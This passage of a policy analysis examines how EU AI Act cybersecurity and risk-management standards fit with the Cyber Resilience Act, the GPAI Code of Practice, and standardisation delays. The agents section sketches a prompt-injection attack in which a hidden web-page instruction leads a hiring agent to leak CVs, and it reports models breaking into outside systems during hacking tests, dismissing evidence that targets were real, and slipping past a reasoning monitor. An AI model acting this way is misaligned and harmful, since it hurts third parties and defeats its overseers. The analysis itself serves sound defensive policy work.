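2. The manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities meet that law's requirements too.
3. The manufacturer's declaration of conformity under that law demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

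The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, refers to these conditions in the new Article 42(3). That provision has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement*.

The third condition stops a supplier from relying on good conventional security alone. Secure passwords and fast updates would not show that the valve software can withstand manipulated sensor readings. Similarly, according to Recital 77 of the EU AI Act, the risk assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act should consider AI-specific weaknesses such as data poisoning. Suppliers therefore avoid duplicate paperwork but still have to do nearly all of the security work.

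Article 13(4) of the Cyber Resilience Act lets a manufacturer include its cybersecurity risk assessment in a risk assessment that another EU law requires. Using one document would make contradictions easier to spot. But the Cyber Resilience Act refers to the health and safety of "users", and the people who drink the water do not use the valve software. A supplier that starts with the cybersecurity assessment has to widen it to include everyone the system could harm.

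The AI Act's conformity assessment procedure normally applies to these products, and for most of the uses in Annex III, including critical infrastructure, the provider assesses its own system. Certain products that the Cyber Resilience Act classes as important or critical are an exception. If the AI Act would allow self-assessment, these products must instead go through the Cyber Resilience Act's procedures for their cybersecurity. Without this exception, adding a high-risk AI function to a sensitive security product could exempt it from outside assessment.

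The main obligations of the Cyber Resilience Act apply from 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. The AI Act's rules for Annex III systems apply nine days earlier, so suppliers will have to prepare for both at once.

### How EN 40000-1-2 fits with the AI cybersecurity draft

EN 40000-1-2, the standard on general principles for the Cyber Resilience Act, came out on 18 November 2026. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* mentions more than 30 further standards in preparation, including detailed ones for particular product types.

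CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements* (2025), the enquiry draft of EN 40000-1-2, describes a general method for any product with digital elements. The manufacturer establishes how people will use the product, sets criteria for acceptable risk, identifies assets and threats, and then estimates and treats the risks. The method could apply equally to a door lock and an AI system, but the contents list has no clause on AI. prEN 18282 could supply what is missing:

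| Step in the draft of EN 40000-1-2 | What prEN 18282 could add |
|---|---|
| Identify assets | A binding annex on AI-specific assets, such as training data |
| Identify threats | Poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws |
| Treat the risks | Measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks |
| Verify and validate | Tests for each kind of attack, with assumptions about the attacker's knowledge |

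The two documents fit together well in these steps but less well on acceptable risk, because the general draft, like prEN 18228, has manufacturers set their own criteria. The valve supplier could decide under the general cybersecurity standard that a weakness is acceptable because an attack would cause little financial loss. But the same weakness could still raise the risk of an outbreak above the supplier's safety limit of one in 1,000 years. Since both laws apply, the supplier has to meet the stricter criterion.

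The European Union's 2026 amendment requires the Commission to request standards that help providers comply with both the AI Act and the product laws in its Annex I, such as those on toys and lifts. The Cyber Resilience Act was not in Annex I when legislators adopted the AI Act, so this duty does not appear to cover a joint standard for those two acts.

### What other industries do

Industrial plants, carmakers and the international AI committee have all had to connect safety standards with other requirements. Each kept separate documents, but they linked them in different ways.

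IEC TR 63069, a 2019 technical report, explains how to use two families of industrial standards together. IEC 61508 covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. IEC 62443 covers the security of industrial control systems. Under the report, security measures should protect the safety functions, safety measures should not weaken security, and engineers should resolve any conflicts between the two. Safety engineers can then assume in their analysis that an effective security environment is in place.

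This division of work is reasonable if an attacker has to break into the waterworks' network to do any harm. Security engineers would keep intruders away from the sensor feed, and safety engineers would calculate how often the sensors fail by accident.

This approach works poorly for AI systems that accept inputs from outsiders, because safety engineers can assume that the network is secure but not that every input is honest. Any applicant can send a CV to the hiring software, so an attacker doesn't need to break in. Even at the waterworks, someone might put a harmless chemical in the water near the sensors and produce the dangerous combination without touching the network.

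The car industry's standards have a more useful link. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, requires carmakers to keep their functional safety and cybersecurity teams in communication. Under ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard, engineers rate the possible damage from an attack in four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. Its suggested safety ratings use the injury classes of ISO 26262, which range from no injuries to life-threatening or fatal ones. A brake failure that could kill someone therefore gets the same severity rating whether a broken chip or an attacker causes it.

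The two standards estimate probability differently. Functional safety engineers consider how often a dangerous driving situation occurs and whether people can avoid the harm, while security engineers rate how feasible an attack is.

JTC 21 could adopt the same approach, with one severity scale for accidents and attacks but separate methods for estimating how likely each is. Physical injury would be fairly easy to include. Harm to fundamental rights would take more work, since there is no settled way to compare, for example, an unfair rejection by hiring software with an invasion of privacy.

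The car industry has found that one standard for functional safety and another for cybersecurity are not enough for AI. A camera system can misread a stop sign because a chip fails, because somebody has stuck on a patch designed to fool the camera, or because low sun produces an image unlike its training data. ISO 26262 covers the chip failure and ISO/SAE 21434 covers the patch. The low sun involves neither a fault nor an attack, so carmakers needed a third standard, ISO 21448, for systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. In 2024 ISO added ISO/PAS 8800, on AI safety in vehicles. Engineers still have to trace the same error through several documents.

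ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, divides AI technology into three classes by how well engineers can assess it. Engineers can assess the first class with existing functional safety standards. For the second, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify the properties the system needs and suitable methods for achieving them. For the third, no known methods provide enough assurance. The report also considers how the system uses AI, since a model that directly controls a safety function needs more scrutiny than one that cannot affect it.

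This would help with the learned model at the waterworks. If the supplier cannot show that the model is reliable enough, it can add a conventional safeguard, such as the chemical sensor wired straight to the valve. ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes similar designs, in which a simpler component supervises the AI or takes over from it. The safeguard helps against both accidents and attacks, provided no single event can disable both the safeguard and the model.

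ISO/IEC TR 5469 also discusses deliberate attacks on AI, so the safety work covers security to some extent. But as a technical report it imposes no requirements. The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series develops this work further, but Portail Qualité listed it as still in preparation in July 2026.

These industries can usually change one component and check what it affects, whereas retraining a model can change its accuracy, robustness and resistance to attack at once. Links between AI standards should therefore require joint testing of each model version, which regular meetings between the teams cannot replace.

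### One integrated standard or several linked ones

A single standard for risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity would solve several of these problems. It would need only one set of definitions and could state who decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. National standards bodies could also check in a single enquiry whether the robustness and security requirements worked together.

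In a single large standard, the slowest subject would hold up all the others. JTC 21 already tried to combine five subjects in its trustworthiness framework, then separated them. If it had kept them together, the lack of a text on robustness would still be delaying the logging requirements. The subjects also change at different speeds. Methods of attack can change within months, while the way a company decides what risk to accept may stay the same for years. If one standard covered both, revising the security tests could reopen disputes over everything else.

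Separate standards seem the better choice for now, but they need stronger links. The five standards for risk management, logging, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity could each cite the other four, but this would take 20 references. If the references were dated, revising one standard would make four of them out of date.

A central standard would need fewer links. It could contain the common definitions, a severity scale and the rules for handling findings from different teams. The other standards would refer to it. JTC 21 could then revise the security tests without amending the robustness standard, as long as the shared terms stayed the same. A mistake in the central standard would affect all the others, so it should contain only what they need to share.

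prEN 18228 is the most natural candidate, because Article 9 already makes risk management responsible for the combined effect of the requirements. It is also still a draft. JTC 21 could correct the reference to prEN 18229-1, require providers to consider security findings in their main risk analysis, and require them to check whether each safety measure creates a new opportunity for attackers.

The first edition of the cybersecurity standard may not be able to include a dated reference to the risk management standard, because a dated reference must cite a published edition. If CEN publishes the cybersecurity standard in January 2027 as forecast, it will probably come out before the risk management standard. JTC 21 could add the reference at the first revision. Until then, the link would have to be in prEN 18228, and suppliers would need to check that their two teams had not each left the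 same failure to the other.

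## General-purpose models and AI agents

JTC 21's standards are for high-risk AI systems and largely don't cover the most capable models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The AI Act regulates general-purpose models under separate rules, which depend on what a model can do rather than how customers use it. The Commission relies on a code of practice instead of standards for these models, and the code covers safety and security together.

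### Why the requested standards leave these models out

The gap is partly due to timing. The Commission published its draft standardisation request in May 2022, when the bill did not yet cover generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content). Hallensleben (2025), in *Generative AI and international standardization*, explains that the request therefore does not mention generative AI, and that JTC 21 had no project on its specifics in late 2024.

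The 2025 revision did not change this. All ten subjects listed by the European Commission still concern high-risk systems, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's research service.

### A component that the supplier cannot inspect

General-purpose models are still used in high-risk systems. Suppose the supplier of the hiring software stops training its own model and instead sends each CV to a large language model run by another company. The supplier remains the provider of a high-risk system, so it has to meet every requirement, including the one in Article 15(5) on poisoned pre-trained components, even though it has no access to the model's training data or weights.

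This rules out the most thorough test for poisoning described earlier, in which the supplier tried each of the 100,000 rare phrases in its training data. With a rented model, the supplier has no such list. Trying every two-word phrase from a vocabulary of 50,000 words would take 2.5 billion attempts, and the trigger might be longer.

Testing a single model version against every requirement also becomes harder. The supplier doesn't have the model file, so it can't calculate a hash to check the version and has to trust the developer's label. When the developer retires that version, the supplier has to repeat its tests on the replacement.

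The Act gives suppliers some help. Developers must document their models for companies that build on them, and the European Commission publishes a standard form with the Transparency chapter of its code of practice. Article 25 also requires a written agreement on the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider of a high-risk system needs. But a small supplier may not have the bargaining power to get much, and even full documentation of the training data would not prove that nobody had tampered with it. The supplier would be safer assuming that the model may be compromised. It could, for instance, compare the model's rankings with those of a simple model of its own and have recruiters review the large disagreements.

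### How the Code of Practice combines safety and security

Independent experts drafted the Code, which the Commission published in July 2025 and later endorsed. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few developers whose models carry "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most advanced capabilities.

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has ten commitments. The developer adopts a written framework (Commitment 1), identifies the systemic risks (2), analyses them (3) and decides whether they are acceptable (4). If they are not, it adds safety mitigations (5), security mitigations (6) or both, and returns to identifying risks. The other commitments cover a report to the Commission's AI Office (7), responsibilities within the company (8), serious incidents (9) and documentation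 (10).

Developers must always assess four risks: loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Discrimination appears only among the examples of other risks to consider, so the hiring software's supplier can learn little from a developer's adherence to the chapter about whether the model ranks people fairly.

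Under the Code, a single decision about acceptable risk covers both safety and security. The developer has to consider a dangerous capability and weak protection against theft together, and may not proceed until the overall risk is acceptable. Under the drafts for high-risk systems, the valve supplier's safety and security teams could reach different verdicts on the same weakness, and it is unclear whose would count.

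The two kinds of mitigation differ in what they act on:

| | Safety mitigations | Security mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep the model from causing harm when people use it | Keep unauthorised people, and the model itself, from taking or tampering with the weights |
| Examples | Filtering training data, training the model to refuse requests, monitoring inputs and outputs | Encrypting the weights, restricting access, background checks on staff |
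| Typical failure | A user talks the model into explaining how to make a weapon | An employee copies the weights |

This boundary differs from the one in the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The Code treats jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) as a safety matter and requires safety mitigations to withstand it. But Article 15(5) of the Act treats inputs designed to make a model err as a cybersecurity matter. A company that builds both a general-purpose model and a high-risk product could therefore have different teams working on the same attack.

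Like prEN 18228, the Code lets developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, though these must include measurable tiers for the four main risks and a safety margin. It is more exact about attackers. Developers must at least protect against a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million, with no existing access to the company. An assessor could test the defences by hiring a similar team to attack them. The definition does not need updating for every new attack, but it does need regular review because better AI tools increase what €1 million can buy.

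The chapter also handles some of the overlap between safety and security well. Its definition of insider threats includes AI models that try to copy their own weights or sabotage the company's work, so developers have to use isolated test environments, a security measure, to address a safety problem. The drafters chose the term "risk modelling" because "threat modelling" already has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. JTC 21 could have taken similar care with the terms "control" and "incident". The Code does not, however, have a general rule for cases where a safety measure weakens security.

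### Access for outside evaluators and protection of model weights

That omission matters most when outside evaluators test a model. The Code normally requires independent evaluations of models with systemic risk, but evaluators who see only the final answers may learn little. If a model refuses a question about a dangerous virus, they cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or was trained to decline.

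The Code therefore provides, where appropriate, for access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, and to its written reasoning, raw outputs and internal calculations. Each of these is also useful to an attacker. For example, a criminal would want a version that refuses nothing, and raw outputs make it easier to build a copy of the model.

The two aims conflict in the appendices. Appendix 3 mentions adapting rate limits so that tests reveal a model's full capabilities, while Appendix 4 lists output rate limits as a protection against theft of the weights. Developers are also supposed to give an adequate number of evaluators access, while limiting how many people can reach unreleased weights through less protected interfaces.

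How much a limit on outgoing data hinders an evaluator depends on the kind of access the evaluator needs. A model with a trillion weights, stored in one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Suppose the developer lets one gigabyte a day leave the test environment (an invented limit). Over 20 working days, the minimum that the Code considers appropriate for most evaluations, a thief could remove at most 2% of the weights. One gigabyte holds roughly 250 million tokens (word fragments), which is plenty for an evaluator who reads only the model's answers. An evaluator who needs the model's raw scores for all 100,000 possible tokens at every step, at two bytes per score, would use up the day's gigabyte after 5,000 tokens, or about eight pages of text.

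Most of this conflict disappears if the evaluator's software runs next to the model and only the results leave. For models already on the market, the Code lists access on the developer's premises or hardware among the options. But the developer then controls the machines and could watch the tests. The Code forbids the developer to store or analyse external evaluators' test data without their permission, but its security staff need to look for signs of theft. They could log how much data leaves and where it goes, without recording what the evaluators asked. Strict access control is still needed, because a limit on outgoing data would not stop an intruder who steals an evaluator's login and uses the unrestricted model without copying it.

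The Code puts security ahead of evaluators' access on one point, the background checks on people who could reach unreleased weights. Otherwise, developers have to consider the security risks of deeper access and take appropriate measures. This leaves developers to balance access against security, and they may prefer to give less access.

The public dispute in 2026 was more about publication than theft. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. In September, more than 100 people had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter calling for evaluators to have full editorial control and pay that does not depend on their findings.

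Losing a trade secret may hurt a company without endangering anyone else, so it is a weaker reason for secrecy than a flaw that attackers could exploit. The Code partly accounts for this difference. Once a model is on the market, the developer generally cannot delay publication of evaluators' findings by more than 30 working days unless there is an exceptional reason, such as a substantial increase in risk. The AI Office has also used the European Commission's *Call for participants* to seek advice on evaluations by outsiders who work inside the companies.

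### The legal effect of following the Code

The Code states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, and unlike a cited harmonised standard, it gives no presumption of conformity. A signatory can use the Code to argue that it complies, but the Commission can still find its measures inadequate. A developer that does not sign must demonstrate compliance another way.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* describes its powers to demand evaluations, restrict sales and fine developers up to 3% of global revenue. The Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August, covers how developers must give the Commission technical access to their models. The conflict between access and security therefore also applies to the Commission's tests.

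### Agents and hidden instructions

An AI agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a web browser or an email account, often for many steps without a person checking. Agents make it harder to separate attacks on a system from harm the system causes.

Suppose the hiring software becomes an agent that reads applicants' personal websites and emails recruiters. One applicant hides an instruction on a web page telling the agent to send the other applicants' CVs to an outside address. If the agent follows it, the applicant's attack on the agent harms the other applicants. The attacker didn't need to steal a password because the agent used permissions the employer had given it.

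The failure involves several documents. prEN 18282 covers hidden instructions in its short clause on generative AI, but leaves out the ordinary access rights that determine what the agent can send. The leaked CVs fall under risk management because they affect fundamental rights. The Code's Safety and Security chapter requires protection against jailbreaking but does not name prompt injection.

Filtering alone is unlikely to solve the problem. If the agent reads 10,000 applications a year and one in 500 contains a hidden instruction, it faces 20 attempts a year. Even if a filter has a 95% chance of stopping each attempt, independently of the others, there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds.

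Limiting the agent's permissions works better. This attack works only if the agent reads text from strangers, has access to private data and can send data out. The supplier could have one component read the websites without access to other applicants' files and pass only a numerical score to the component that writes the emails. A hidden instruction could still inflate the score, but it could no longer make the software send out anyone's CV.

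### Four breaches without an attacker

Prompt injection involves an attacker, but models can also cause security breaches without one. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' systems although no outsider had attacked or misled them.

All four happened during tests of the models' hacking skills. In each test, a model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard in such tests.

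- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise, because it had the same name as the fictional target.
- An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts and stopped once it had concluded that they were real. When Anthropic reran the test from earlier points, the model usually carried on, so the stop may have been luck.
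- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, after it had been unable to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents known by then as closer to operational failures. In September it was more critical of the models, finding that they had tended to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic also believes that proper isolation would have prevented the breaches. These explanations are compatible, since each breach required both an open connection and a model that would attack.

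Several things went wrong, and they fall under different requirements. The last column of the table shows which requirement would probably cover each one if the agent were part of a high-risk system.

| Failure | Under the Code | Under the drafts for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| The test environment was open to the internet | Partly security mitigations | Conventional security, outside prEN 18282 |
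| The models dismissed signs that targets were real | Loss of control and safety mitigations | Unclear |
| Tests before release gave no warning | Model evaluations | Risk management |
| Anthropic found the January breach only in August | Monitoring and incident reporting | Logging and monitoring after release |

The Code addresses the open connection less directly than it seems to. It lists isolated environments as a way to stop models from copying themselves out, and Commitment 6 concerns unauthorised access to the developer's own models. Neither clearly covers a model that breaks into somebody else's database without copying out its weights. Similarly, the Code requires developers to secure evaluations against risks to the model, but it does not explicitly mention risks from the model to outsiders. Yet it also provides for tests of versions with few safeguards, so a safety requirement can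 create the danger that isolation has to contain.

The models' behaviour is even harder to place in JTC 21's drafts. prEN 18282 deals with malicious third parties, and none were involved. Robustness means performing well despite errors and unusual conditions, but these models were, if anything, too persistent at their task. That leaves risk management, but prEN 18228 counts damage to data only if it can affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights, so a break-in that exposed only a company's source code might not count. The drafters could close this gap by requiring providers of agents to treat unauthorised actions against outsiders as a hazard, whatever the cause.

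Under the Code, a developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware that its model was involved. The deadline is of little use if the developer does not look for breaches. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 test records, missed the January incident. After finding it, the company scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other cases as serious.

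Isolation would not have prevented every incident of this kind. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in a test for which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access. In that test, protection had to come from the model's behaviour, live monitoring or tighter limits on what it could reach.

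A requirement for better behaviour would need a reliable test, which does not yet exist. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. But the newer models acted only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, and nobody knows how often they would do the same on the real internet. Monitoring a model's reasoning does not solve this either, because Anthropic found that its new offline monitor would have accepted Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation and missed the attack.

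### The European Commission's response

Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that Commission officials were already in talks with both companies on 31 July. On 9 October, the Commission's scientific panel held a special meeting on what the Commission described, in safety terms, as "incidents of loss of control of models".

By then, the AI Office had sent its first formal requests for information to developers of the most advanced models. It sent them to OpenAI and Anthropic because it judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The Commission was right to ask about both safety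 and security, since neither label covers all the causes.

The Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic in early December. Formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The main legal obstacle is the Act's exemption for research and for testing before a model goes on the market, which some lawyers argue covers these tests. People familiar with the matter say the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. That definition does not seem to fit a test that reached the internet by mistake. Signatories to the Code accept that they should also manage systemic risk during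 development. However, a voluntary code cannot extend the law, so if the exemption applies, some of the Code's most important safeguards before release may depend on the companies' promises.

### Whether to turn the Code into standards

EU legislators intended harmonised standards for general-purpose models to follow the code of practice. Article 40 of the Act requires the Commission to request such standards "as applicable", and Article 55 lets developers rely on a code of practice only until a harmonised standard is available. A standard would give developers the presumption of conformity and could give evaluators and suppliers more precise terms. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter want the same minimum conditions at every frontier company, though they do not ask for a European standard. Detailed requirements for evaluator access in a standard would help make those conditions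 consistent, even though harmonised standards, like the code, are voluntary.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the chapter may shape expectations for advanced AI around the world. If so, there is a case for putting its requirements into a standard before each country develops its own.

Hallensleben gives the main reasons to wait. Standards bodies usually start work once a technology is fairly stable, and generative AI is not. The committee would also need engineers from the leading developers, who are busy competing and do not make standards work a priority. In 2024 Hallensleben thought the capabilities of large models might be levelling off, but they have since risen quickly, which strengthens the argument for waiting. Hallensleben's list of possible standards for generative AI includes test methods and watermarks but nothing on containing a model, which would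 be an obvious candidate two years later.

JTC 21 is also slow. The first AI Act standard took about 41 months from the Commission's request to its citation. At that pace, a request in January 2027 would lead to a cited standard in mid-2030.

Standardisation should probably begin with the topics that depend least on unsettled research, including the isolation of test environments, secure access for evaluators, the content of incident reports and the division of responsibilities within a company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) already offers a detailed checklist for dividing responsibilities that draws on other safety-critical industries. Risk tiers and tests of model behaviour should stay in the Code for now. The Code should also require developers to protect outsiders from a model under test, as well as protecting the model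 from outsiders, to close the gap that the 2026 incidents exposed.

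## Deadlines, consensus and revision

Slow drafting is one reason to leave general-purpose models to a code of practice for now, and it has already changed the law for high-risk systems. In its 2023 request, the Commission gave CEN and CENELEC until April 2025 to deliver. They missed that date, and the Commission updated the request in June to extend the deadline to August, which they also missed, according to the European Parliament's timeline. The August date was never realistic, because no draft had reached enquiry by June and a draft needs several months to get from enquiry to publication.

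### How the delay changed the law

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to make the start of the high-risk rules depend on the standards. A transition period would begin once standards and common specifications were available, and the rules would apply to Annex III uses by 2 December 2027 at the latest, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. Legislators rejected this link and set fixed dates, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. For Annex III uses, they chose 2 December 2027, the latest date in the Commission's proposal.

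Fixed dates seem the better choice. Under the Commission's proposal, an expert whose employer wanted the rules to start later could have gained time by prolonging an argument in the committee. Now slow drafting mainly hurts providers, who have to comply without a presumption of conformity. But a weak standard will look more attractive as December 2027 approaches.

The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply. The European Parliament and Council give late standards as one reason for the postponement, along with late guidance, late common specifications and the slow creation of national authorities. The rules might therefore have needed postponing even if JTC 21 had been on time.

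### What consensus does with an open question

In standards work, consensus means that no important group maintains its opposition on a substantial issue. A standard can reach consensus even if some participants disagree with it or its content is wrong.

Suppose the experts disagree about whether testers of the hiring software should have the model's weights. Experiments can show how much the weights help an attacker, but not which attacker a provider should prepare for. The experts will probably settle on wording that neither side opposes, such as "the provider shall justify its assumptions about the attacker's knowledge". Each supplier and assessor then has to answer the question again, and their answers may differ.

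This kind of compromise is hard to reconcile with the Commission's checklist, which rules out arbitrary choices. Leaving the question out is no easier, because the European Commission (2025) told Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, that it wanted standards to cover all elements of the Act's requirements. A draft vague enough for the committee to accept may therefore fail the Commission's assessment, but making it precise enough to pass may lose the national vote.

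The vote is also a blunt way to settle a technical dispute, because each national body accepts or rejects the whole document. A body that objects to a single test has to decide whether the objection is worth delaying the rest of the document. Normally it can support the draft at enquiry and expect the working group to consider its comments before the formal vote, but CEN and CENELEC changed this procedure in October 2025.

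### The measures of October 2025

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC met from 14 to 16 October 2025 and adopted what the organisations called an exceptional package of measures. JTC 21 was to form a small group of experts already active in the work. This group would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for information and final comments. Any draft that passed its enquiry could be published without a formal vote. JTC 21 would leave comments from the enquiry for the next version, which it would start preparing immediately after publication. The aim was to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

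CEN-CENELEC defended the package as a temporary response to urgent demand. It pointed out that the working groups would still see every draft and that the enquiry would remain open to everyone. CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) reports that several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. Critics objected to the smaller drafting group and the missing steps.

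The history of EN 18286, the quality management standard, gives an idea of how much time each measure could save:

| Stage | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Request to enquiry | 29 months |
| Enquiry to publication | 9 months |
| Publication to citation | 2.5 months |

Writing the draft took most of the time, so a small group that writes faster could save far more time than skipping a vote would. About five months passed between this draft's failed vote in January 2026 and the end of its formal vote in June. A draft that passed its enquiry could save about that long by skipping the formal vote, but it would keep any mistakes identified in the comments.

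For subjects at the research frontier, this is a serious drawback. Suppose a national body pointed out in June 2026 that the cybersecurity draft's definition of an adversarial example covers only small changes, but CEN publishes the draft unchanged in January 2027 and JTC 21 then spends six months on a new version. If that version takes as long as EN 18286 did to go from enquiry to citation, the correction will arrive in mid-2028. Providers would have spent the first six months or so of the high-risk rules using a definition that the national body had already shown to be too narrow.

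The shortcut may also make votes harder to win. A national body that supports a draft can no longer count on changes before publication, so one with a serious objection has more reason to vote no. The quality management draft went to its first vote soon after the boards' decision and failed. It is unknown whether the new rule influenced any country's vote. The committee then had to deal with the comments and hold a formal vote after all.

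If the committee holds back a flawed standard in 2027, there may be no standard, and providers would have to interpret the Act themselves. Small companies would find this hardest. Publishing early is reasonable when the outstanding comments concern clarity or layout. If a comment shows that unsafe products can pass a test, the committee should correct the draft before publishing it, even if members voted to approve it.

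### Which drafts used the shortcut

CEN-CENELEC did not name the six drafts. According to CMS, the fast-tracked work concerned trustworthiness, datasets and bias. The trustworthiness framework still included accuracy and robustness at the time, so the six drafts probably covered both. If so, the small group did not solve the hardest problem, because work on accuracy and robustness started again as new projects in August 2026.

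No draft is known to have skipped the formal vote. EN 18286 went through one in June. The cybersecurity draft could be the first to skip the vote if its enquiry was positive, but the result is not public. CEN expects the logging standard about a year after the start of its enquiry. That is longer than EN 18286 took with a formal vote, so CEN's schedule does not seem to depend on skipping it.

By early December 2026, CEN and CENELEC had published one of the requested standards, and those on cybersecurity and logging were forecast for 2027. The package has therefore missed its target. However, three drafts entered enquiry in May 2026, and they might have taken even longer without the package.

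### Why the standards are late

Commission officials blamed much of the delay on a shortage of technical expertise. Hallensleben's list of challenges includes the range of interests, attempts to renegotiate the Act and the need to write standards while research is still under way. The Commission also contributed to the delay by issuing its request before the Act was final and later ruling out the international standard on quality management, although it had good reasons for both decisions.

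No study has measured how much each cause contributed. Comparing the drafts gives some indication, because they depend on unsettled research to very different degrees:

| Subject | Dependence on unsettled research | Start of enquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | Low | October 2025 |
| Cybersecurity | High | May 2026 |
| Logging | Low | May 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | High | Not yet |

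Quality management needs no new science, yet its standard appeared 15 months after the original deadline, so causes other than missing science must be enough to produce a long delay. The standards on accuracy and robustness will be much later. If their drafts entered enquiry in December 2026 and followed the logging draft's timetable, they would appear about 32 months after the deadline.

The extra 17 months may be due to unsettled science, a shortage of authors, or both. The committee was urgently looking for people to write on accuracy and robustness. The two causes are hard to separate because few people can write requirements for something that researchers do not yet know how to measure, and those who can are in demand elsewhere.

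The cybersecurity draft complicates the comparison further, because it depends much more on unresolved research questions than the logging draft but reached enquiry three weeks earlier. This may be partly because logging shared a framework with accuracy and robustness and had to wait until the committee separated them. The cybersecurity drafters also seem to have left many of the difficult decisions to providers. Unsettled research can therefore make a standard vaguer without delaying it, and this effect will not appear in a record of missed deadlines.

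Disputes about the meaning of the Act probably matter most for datasets and bias. Statisticians have several ways to measure whether hiring software rejects more women than men, but choosing between them means deciding what counts as fair. *European standardization in flux* (Hennessy and Mügge, 2026) offers some evidence for this. Hennessy and Mügge compared the work of CEN-CENELEC, ETSI and ISO/IEC, using documents, observations at events and conversations with policymakers and lobbyists, including ten research interviews. They found that the Commission had intervened exceptionally heavily in the AI work, especially on fundamental rights. Most of the people they spoke to would talk freely only off the record, so outsiders cannot check those accounts. The study also examined control over the drafting, not the causes of delay.

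The evidence suggests that disagreement, a difficult process and a shortage of people were enough to make even the easiest standard more than a year late. Unsettled research probably explains much of the additional delay for accuracy and robustness, but nobody can say how much.

### Who takes part and who decides

When research cannot settle a question, the answer depends more on who takes part in the discussions. According to the European Commission, the participants include seven of its officials, registered as observers, five of whom are from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation. The Commission also says it has no power over a standard's technical content, as long as that content matches the law.

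Hennessy and Mügge describe a more active role, and warn that using such influence could damage the legitimacy of European standardisation. The two accounts can both be true, because legal advice can also shape a standard. An official who explains that the Act would not allow a proposed clause is giving legal advice, but that advice may decide the content on a question such as which risks are acceptable.

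The complaint that large technology companies dominate JTC 21 is harder to assess. In March 2025 the committee's inclusiveness group sent its members a questionnaire. According to the European Commission, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. However, "independents" could include consultants who work for technology companies. A count of members also doesn't measure how much time each has to write, and a company can pay someone to work on a draft every week while a university researcher may manage only the occasional meeting.

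Groups that represent the public have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for risk management and quality management. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in all the working groups and helped with EN 18286 from the beginning, as CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* notes. But their budgets are small. The EU gives ANEC about €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation ETUC about €366,000, which has to cover their standards work on all subjects, including AI.

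The Commission argues that industry should have a central role because it has the expertise and will use the standards. This argument is convincing for test methods, since the people who build models know a lot about how those models fail. It is less convincing for deciding what risk is acceptable. A developer has no special knowledge of how many wrongful rejections job applicants should have to tolerate, and it has a financial interest in the answer.

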